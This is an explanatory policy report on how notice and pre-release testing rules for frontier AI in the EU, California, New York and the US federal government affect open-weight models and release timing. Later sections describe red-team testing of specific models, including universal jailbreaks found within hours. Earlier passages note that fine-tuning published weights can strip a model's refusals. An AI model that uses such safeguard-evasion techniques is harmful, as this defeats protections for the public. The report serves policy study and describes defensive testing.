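# How government notice and pre-release testing rules for frontier AI affect open-weight models

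## Notice, testing and open weights: the background

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their time, such as those behind the leading chatbots and coding agents. Since 2023, governments have adopted or proposed rules that require developers to tell officials about such a model, test it for dangerous abilities, or both, before outsiders can use it. Some of these rules let the developer choose the tests. Critics complain that the rules slow AI development and that they fall hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download. Critics often raise the two complaints together, but each needs different evidence, and both depend on exactly what a developer publishes and what a rule requires.

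### Weights, and what publishing them allows

An AI model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training adjusts the weights over a vast number of examples until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. Training is the expensive part, but anyone with the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without repeating it.

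An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, described the consequences of publishing a model's weights. Users can fine-tune the model (train it further on new data), store its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines, or merge it with other models, all for far less than the cost of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning can teach a model a neglected language, but attackers can also use it to remove the model's refusals. Users can run the model on their own computers, which lets a hospital or bank keep its data on site. The developer can no longer see what people do with the model or take it back. For example, the French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no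 single party controls.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, points out that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. It argues that the danger of malicious modification at the frontier therefore comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

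People often call these models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Open-source software comes with the code that others need to inspect, rebuild and redistribute it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot reproduce the model from scratch. The weights matter most for safety rules because they are enough to repurpose a model. License terms offer little protection. Meta's license prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

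A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner runs. Customers reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The developer can filter those requests, close an abuser's account, fix a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. These controls don't make a closed model secure, because users find prompts that get around its safeguards, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can also weaken the safeguards. Between closed and fully open release, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers or widen access in stages. An open-weight model can also run on a commercial hosting service, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with such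 hosts. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public.

### A ladder of rules

Rules for frontier models differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. From lightest to heaviest:

1. Notice only. The developer tells a government that something exists or will soon exist. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the Executive Office of the President's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), imposed this on owners of very large computing clusters, who had to report where the machines were and how much computing power they had.
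2. Notice plus tests that the developer chooses. Under the same order, developers of large models had to hand over the results of their red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw out a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. Until federal guidance existed, the duty covered whatever tests in certain areas a company had run.
3. Notice plus prescribed tests. The rule itself fixes what the test contains and what counts as a pass. US car safety standards are a familiar example from outside AI: federal regulations fix the crash tests and the injury limits, and manufacturers certify their own cars against them.
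4. Prior approval, also called licensing or preclearance. Release waits for a government's consent. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licenses for AI models in 2023, a plan that Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani list in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*.

The two complaints matter here as they apply to the two lighter kinds of rule, notice alone and notice with tests the developer chooses. Prescribed tests and prior approval are included for comparison. Public argument often blurs the distinction between the lighter and heavier rules. Some commentators discussed the US order of June 2026 alongside proposals for a drug-style regulator, but NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) emphasizes that the order's text expressly authorizes no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

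Executive Order 14110 required companies to report red-team results, but as worded, a company that had run no relevant tests had none to report. The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to write guidance on red-teaming, which reported results would have to follow once it was issued. That would have moved the order partway from a reporting duty toward prescribed tests, though it set no pass mark.

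### Executive Order 14110 and the reporting rule

The American dispute over notice rules and open weights developed around an executive order that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models," which the order defined as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose serious risks to security or public health. A model met the definition even if it had safeguards against dangerous use.

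Companies had to report their training activities and how they protected them from attack, who owned and held the model weights and how they secured them, and the results of their red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance, those results covered biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's potential to copy itself. The requirement to report how weights were secured suits a closed developer better than one that plans to publish them, but section 4.2 did not forbid publication.

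The order set temporary technical conditions until Commerce wrote its own. The reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full theoretical speed, would need about eleven and a half days to train a model using 10^26 operations.

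On January 26, 2024, Commerce began by sending a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. On September 11, it proposed a permanent scheme in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security about any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned for the next six months. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to requests for clarification. The proposal raised the networking threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second and left biological models to a separate survey. It did not require any tests or make companies wait for the bureau's reply before training or releasing a model.

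The bureau expected the burden to be small. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced, exceeded the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. The estimate includes the time to answer the government's questions but not the time to run the tests whose results the government requested.

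The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025 and revoked the order, one of 78 actions canceled that day by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and the bureau had observed that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". The episode therefore offers little direct evidence on either complaint, and is important for the arguments it started.

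### The first arguments about openness

Reactions split within days. The Hardcore Software newsletter essay *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* called the order premature and a case of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving established firms. It also referred readers to a protest letter from leaders in open-source AI.

Narayanan and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford who favor openness, wrote the day after the order that it was good news for open models on balance, mainly because of what it left out. It did not require licenses, which they oppose, or make developers liable for what users do with a model. Severe enough liability would amount to a ban on releasing weights. They did not think the reporting duty would stop open releases, because every open model up to then fell well below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

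They worried that a register of large models could later become a step towards licensing. If reporting proved burdensome, some developers might train just under the threshold, splitting the market between unconstrained frontier models and slightly weaker ones built to escape the paperwork. They also saw a safety gap, because once a developer has published a model, someone else can cheaply fine-tune it to behave very differently, and nobody would have to register the result. They doubted that any computing threshold could predict which models were risky, but thought that the reports, taken together, might help the government understand the field as a whole.

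Others wanted much tighter control. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) weighed the benefits of open release against its risks and looked for other ways to secure the benefits. Several of its contributors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Narayanan and colleagues described the Centre's position as support for licenses, liability and audits and, in some cases, for not releasing models at all.

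Much of this disagreement was about what to compare an open model with. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already make possible. A model that gives instructions just as easily found with a search engine adds almost no marginal risk on that point, however alarming the instructions are. Kapoor and colleagues first identify a specific threat and describe the existing risk and defenses. They then assess what the open model adds, how hard that addition would be to defend against and how uncertain the answer is. When they applied this method to earlier research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, they found that most studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk. This lack of evidence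 did not establish that open models were safe.

The measure can understate how much risk grows over a long series of releases. If each new model is compared only with the last, every increase can look small, but ten increases of 5 percent raise the risk by 63 percent in total.

The order had also called for a separate study of open weights. NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) opened a public consultation in February 2024, and the agency reported in July. It adopted a stricter version of the marginal risk test, counting a risk only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technology and smaller AI models, and greater than what already-published weights made possible. NTIA admitted that hardly any evidence could meet all three conditions in advance, because researchers mostly study models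 already released. It also warned that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to release another, which people who use the concept of marginal risk sometimes forget.

NTIA considered three options: restricting the publication of model weights, monitoring the risks, or accepting and promoting openness. It chose monitoring because it concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the power to act, including by licensing models before release. NTIA wanted significant evidence of risk before the government imposed such restrictions, because they would heavily burden open-weight developers.

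NTIA also recommended that the government set criteria for which models should undergo testing before their weights become widely available, with the results made public where possible, though people often remember its position as leaving open models alone. So in 2024, an agency that supported open weights already saw pre-release testing as compatible with them. It also noted that monitoring imposes obligations that smaller companies may find expensive.

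Both assessments reflect the time when they were made. The 2023 reassurance assumed that open models were well below the reporting threshold, but open-weight developers have since moved much closer to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimated that the best closed models led open-weight models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. Rules for frontier models can now apply to developers who publish weights, which was hardly a practical concern when the debate began.

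### Slower development and disadvantage are separate questions

A rule can hold back open-weight releases without slowing AI development. For example, a rule might require 30 days' notice before release and leave testing to the developer. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models on the same day. Both need 30 days to prepare for launch anyway, so the notice period delays neither launch, and their researchers keep using the models in the meantime. One company keeps its model closed, tests it with its filters running, and starts with a few customers, widening access as it learns more. The other had planned to publish its model's weights, but it cannot rely on filters that users will remove, and its lawyers cannot tell which tests officials would consider adequate, so it offers the model only through an API.

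The reverse can happen too. Suppose the rule barred both companies from using their finished models for 60 days, even for their own research. Work that depended on the new models would slow down at both, and neither would gain on the other. That kind of harm would show up in release dates and the pace of research, while finding the other kind requires looking at which models are released with their weights and which are available only through an API.

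## What current and proposed rules ask of developers

Few rules make every developer wait a fixed time before releasing a model. In California and the European Union, a developer can submit its safety report on the day it releases a model, and the 30-day review in the US order of June 2026 is voluntary. Two proposals in Congress would let officials stop a model. Most of these rules and proposals mention published weights only in passing, if at all.

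### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It places extra duties on companies that offer models "with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below that threshold.

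Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. Companies plan the computing for a large training run well in advance, so the deadline can fall months before release. In the same notice, the company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The company doesn't have to stop training or delay release while the Commission considers the argument.

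Article 55 requires companies to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not name specific tests or set a pass mark, but the word "standardised" leaves room for prescribed tests once European standards bodies have written them.

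Until then, companies can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs its safety chapter writes its own framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, and evaluates each model, using methods it chooses, for at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model closely resembles one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.

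The company then gives the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market. If the company supplies an interim report, it can have up to 15 more business days for the full one. The report therefore needn't delay a release, but the company has to do the testing behind it before then. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French open-weight developer Mistral signed the code, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign still have to satisfy Article 55 and must show the Commission how they have done so.

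The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier open-weight model has the full set of duties. The code adjusts one of these duties by requiring signatories to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most downstream developers do not take on these duties.

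The main change in 2026 came in August, when the Commission gained the power, under the Act's timetable, to enforce the duties, which had applied since August 2, 2025. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly postponed rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring software, and left the notification and evaluation duties in place.

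### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Any company that has trained such a model, or started to train one, is a "frontier developer" under the law. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

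Every frontier developer must publish a short report before or when it deploys a new or substantially changed model. The report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

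Companies publish these reports on their websites. California does not ask developers to notify a state office before releasing a model. The state privately receives two narrower kinds of report. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

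California's law addresses testing indirectly, by requiring large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and what they do about it. The law lists the topics the framework must cover but lets each company choose its methods. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California should carry out the law, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise, while public bodies check their claims. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies that promise less in their frameworks therefore have fewer commitments they can be penalized for breaking.

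SB 53 has no special rule for open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing weights. The framework must cover security for "unreleased" weights, which implies that some developers will release theirs.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law drops that ban and follows California's approach, with the same computing and revenue thresholds. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and large developers must file ownership details with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines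 can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers still choose their own tests and don't have to wait for the state before releasing a model.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Ziosi counts among the laws that SB 53 inspired. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Republican colleagues are sponsoring a federal bill that would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier models. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill also groups the Illinois law with California's and New York's as "closely related", and the override clause targets all three.

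### Executive Order 14409 and the framework behind it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns defending government computers. Section 3, the part that matters to developers, directed several agencies to do two things within 60 days, by August 1.

The order directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Unlike Biden's order and the state laws, it has no computing threshold, so a company can't work out from public information whether its model is covered. The company can ask, and the agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

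The other was to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together so that, for example, operators of critical infrastructure can prepare their defenses. A public launch may come later. The arrangement assumes a staged release, which suits a closed model better than one whose weights will be published.

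The order doesn't require developers to run tests, hand over results or wait for an answer, and it sets no penalty for not taking part. It also doesn't specify what happens if the government objects to the results. Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models. "Publication" and "distribution" fit the release of open weights well, although the order never mentions open weights by name. Section 3(c) doesn't stop Congress from creating a licensing power, however, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal authority intact.

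The administration finished the framework in August but did not plan to publish it, so its terms are known only from press reports. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relied on people briefed at White House meetings, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. That exclusion is not in the order, so a later administration could drop it without amending the order.

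According to Axios' sources, the review would last 30 days and involve officials from several parts of the administration. The models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access during the review. Axios did not specify whose employees. A limit on government staff alone would be ordinary protection for trade secrets, but a limit on the developer's own staff would interrupt internal use of a finished model, so a voluntary review could slow research as well as release. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which makes a model less likely to change after review but leaves less time to fix problems before launch.

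### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The six companies are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

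On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding and gives the end of December as the deadline for hiring external safety auditors. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

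These commitments cover how a company governs itself. They do not require it to notify officials about a particular model or test it before release, so they give the government no obvious way to delay a release. They could still affect open-weight development, because Meta and Nvidia have both published model weights and their new auditors may have views on whether the companies should do so again.

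### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed proposal in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Trahan and two more members from each party. It would turn much of the state approach into federal law and add government-licensed outside inspectors and a power to stop a model in an emergency, both of which the California law lacks.

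The bill uses California's computing threshold of 10^26 operations but sorts companies by spending as well as revenue. A large frontier developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. A very large one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Some companies that California treats as small would therefore count as large under the bill. For example, an investor-funded laboratory could spend $1 billion and earn $20 million a year, well under California's $500 million line. Open-weight developers can easily fit that description because they give their main product away.

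Under the bill, every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would resemble the one California requires, except that even the smallest developers would have to include their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. But the bill asks for assessments made under the company's safety framework, and only large developers have to write one. A smaller company without a framework might therefore have nothing to report, as could happen under Biden's order. All frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

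Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, hire an independent auditor every year to check that they had followed it, and send the department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They would also have to register, and could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. Violations would carry a fine of $10,000 a day. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it, as they could with a license application.

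Very large developers would face ongoing inspection by an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The inspector would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its fixes, and the inspector would then have seven days to judge whether they were adequate. The company would also have to send the government its own report within 30 days of receiving the inspector's. None of these deadlines depends on a release date, so a company could launch a model between inspections.

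The inspector, rather than the company, would choose how to assess the risks. To get a license, the inspector would have to submit its benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The bill itself prescribes no tests, but the under secretary would write minimum requirements for both the assessments and the companies' frameworks, and could use them to prescribe tests later. A model would pass if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, but the bill sets no numerical threshold for that judgment.

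#### Published weights in the bill

The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", meaning a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that offers a model through an API and later decides to publish its weights would therefore need a new report, because users could then remove the model's safeguards. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for such modifications. The under secretary could also order a special assessment of a very large developer after a substantial modification, but if the modification was publishing the weights, the developer could no longer recall them.

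Two definitions could also affect open-weight releases. One excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can already find in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". This works like NTIA's 2024 marginal risk test, which compared a new release with weights already in circulation, but with a narrower baseline. A developer could use the exclusion by showing that its model's answers are in textbooks, but not by showing that a rival's downloadable model gives the same answers.

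The other definition concerns downstream developers. When measuring a model's training, the bill counts the original run plus any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". California uses nearly the same formula. If a small company downloads an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and briefly fine-tunes it, the company could be said to have made a frontier model because the total exceeds the threshold, or not to have made one because it did not carry out the original training. The Commission's one-third guideline avoids this problem, and a similar guideline would make the bill clearer.

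#### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable on a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model out of use for up to 135 days before any renewal, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the final order was issued. Violating an order could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, 10 years in prison. Ordinary breaches of the reporting and inspection duties would carry a maximum penalty of $1 million a day.

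A developer may release its model unless an order stops it, so this is a power to intervene rather than a requirement for prior approval. Its effect on open-weight models would depend on timing. Before publication, an order could stop a release completely. After publication, it would cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned and merged ones, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights would apparently remain free to use them. Officials who doubted a model's safety would therefore have a strong reason to act before the weights were published, using whatever evidence they had by then.

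The bill is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows only its introduction and referral to two House committees on July 23. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

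An earlier version of the bill, which Trahan and Obernolte proposed in June, would have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI's current budget is $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The version introduced in July leaves out this funding and relies on private inspectors for the regular assessments.

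### The Senate talks

A separate proposal under negotiation in the Senate went further, but it had no written text. In September, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were discussing the bill. It would make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and give federal courts a role in disputes with the government. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported this for Reuters from unnamed Senate aides and others close to the talks.

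Under the reported terms of a US Senate bill, summarized in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

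The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators also hadn't settled how much power the government would have. The reported terms contain no mention of open weights.

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election. As of December 2026, the Senate idea is therefore a sign of what some lawmakers would accept, but it is not a rule that developers can plan around.

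### Which of these are notice and testing rules?

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What is due, and when | Who chooses the tests | Must release wait? | Maximum penalty | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with Code of Practice; in force | Models above 10^25 operations, or designated | Notice within two weeks; model report by market launch | Developer, often with outside evaluators | No, but testing comes first | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Covered in full at systemic risk |
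| California SB 53; in force | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Public report by release | Developer | No | $1 million per violation | No special rule |
| New York RAISE Act; from January 1, 2027 | As in California | Much as in California; incidents within 72 hours | Developer | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No special rule |
| Order 14409 and framework; voluntary | Models the NSA director designates | Access for up to 30 days | Government, in secret | Only if the developer takes part | None | Not named in the order; reportedly excluded by the framework |
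| White House Accord; voluntary | Six companies | Auditors by December 31, 2026 | No release tests reported | No | None | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act; in committee | Models above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Public report by release; inspections for the largest | Developer; licensed inspector for the largest | Only under an emergency order | $1 million a day; $10 million for defying an order | Releasing weights can require a new assessment |
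| Senate talks; stalled | Most advanced models | Possibly proof of reasonable steps | In dispute | If the government blocks it | None reported | None reported |

The EU's law is the clearest example of a rule that requires developers to notify a regulator and evaluate their models but lets them choose the evaluations. A developer that chooses badly risks a fine, and the Commission can also order its model off the market.

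California's and New York's laws come close to being notice and testing rules, but they are better described as disclosure laws. The report required at release goes to the public, and the duty to test comes from a document the company writes itself. The laws therefore require less of developers than critics of notice rules usually assume.

Order 14409 also involves notice and testing, but only for companies that volunteer. The government chooses the tests and keeps them classified, so a participating developer may find them harder to prepare for than published tests, although no one can fine it for failing.

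The FRONTIER Act would be a notice and testing rule for most companies it covers. The largest would also face inspectors whose methods the government approves, and all of them could face an emergency stop. The Senate's blocking power would be stricter still. How close it came to prior approval would depend on whether a developer could release its model while officials were still deciding, which the negotiators never made public.

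## How notice and testing delay a release

A developer usually has weeks of work left between finishing a model and launching it. A government review delays the launch only if it runs past the end of that work, and only by the extra time. It is therefore hard to estimate the delay from the length of the review window without also knowing the company's schedule.

### From final candidate to launch

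The final candidate is the version of a model that the developer intends to release unless testing turns up a problem. Once this version exists, the developer measures what it can do in dangerous fields such as hacking and biology, builds safeguards and tries to break them, writes a public safety report (usually called a system card), prepares servers, sets prices, and often gives a few customers early access. Officials can test the model during nearly all of this work. They need access to the model and some help from the developer's engineers, but the developer can continue its other preparations.

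A few steps can't overlap. The company can't repair a fault until someone finds it, and it must then test the repair. It also can't change the model much during the review, or officials will have results for a version that nobody uses.

Counting in days from the day the candidate is ready, the effect on the launch date is:

> added delay = max(0, review time + time to fix what the review finds − the developer's own remaining launch time)

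A 30-day review that finds nothing to fix delays the launch by 9 days if the company has 21 days of its own work left, and by none if it has 35 days left. The formula stops at zero because finishing the review before the company's work is done doesn't bring the launch forward.

Suppose officials report on day 30 that a safeguard fails, and the company needs 10 days to repair and retest it. The added delay grows to 19 days for the company with 21 days of work left, and to 5 days for the one with 35. If officials had reported the fault on day 12, the company could have fixed it by day 22, during the review, with no further delay. Only the part of a repair that runs past the end of the review can add delay, and only if the company's own testers would have missed the fault.

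A backlog makes the review longer because the developer has to wait even when no one is testing. If reviewers spend the first 14 days on another company's model, a 30-day review ends on day 44. With the same 10-day repair, the company with 35 days of work left launches 19 days late and the one with 21 days left launches 33 days late. A firm limit on the review window prevents this added delay but leaves less time for testing. Executive Order 14409 offers the government up to 30 days of access, so a 14-day queue should leave reviewers with 16 days to test.

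The delay also depends on which event has to wait, and the order's 30 days come before a model first goes to trusted partners. A company with 35 days left before launch might plan to spend the last 14 on a partner preview. The preview would start on day 21, but the review runs to day 30, so the preview and the launch both slip by nine days, even though the review is shorter than the time left before launch.

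Rules that only require notice add no review time. California and the EU come close to this, since a developer can file its report on launch day. There, only testing or paperwork that the developer would otherwise have skipped can delay a release.

The last term in the formula is the hardest to determine, because only the developer knows when it would have launched without the review, and it may have reasons to misstate that date. It can present a hopeful date as a firm one if it dislikes the review, or deny that there was any delay if it wants officials' goodwill. Outsiders can usually work out only the shortest and longest delays consistent with the public dates.

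### How long testing takes

Recent releases suggest that a careful developer already spends about a month on outside safety testing. Four private firms attacked the safeguards of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's July 2026 model family, from June 3 until its general launch 36 days later, and OpenAI fixed what they found along the way, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of similar work in the weeks before that model's June launch, by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private firms and Anthropic's own staff. Thousands of hours of testing can fit into weeks, since ten people working full time complete 2,000 hours in five weeks.

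Computing time is even less of an obstacle. OpenAI's automated search for attacks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, which would take about three days on 10,000 such chips. Testing takes weeks because testers repeatedly find a weakness, wait for engineers to patch it and try again.

Testers can find a weakness very quickly. They look mainly for jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get around a model's safeguards, and especially for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests. Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote on June 9 that the institute's team had developed a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "within a few hours of access". SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the team spent two more days extending it so that it sometimes worked for multi-step tasks. Davies called this substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak. UK AISI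 also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 for cyber tasks in every round of testing before launch, often within hours.

Fixing reported weaknesses does not prove that none remain. OpenAI worked to close the specific holes that UK AISI reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones if it kept looking, and OpenAI launched anyway. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant. A review that ends only when testers stop finding weaknesses might therefore never finish. Whether a review has a fixed end date could matter more to developers than whether it lasts two weeks or four.

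### The reviewers and their capacity

In the United States, CAISI does most of this work. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first of these in 2024, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that the two older agreements continued in updated form. The agreements cover tests before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often give testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that they can see what the model itself can do.

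NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. Counting from 2024, that is roughly one or two a month. The agreements also cover models already on the market, so the total isn't limited to pre-release reviews. NIST did not say how long any evaluation took.

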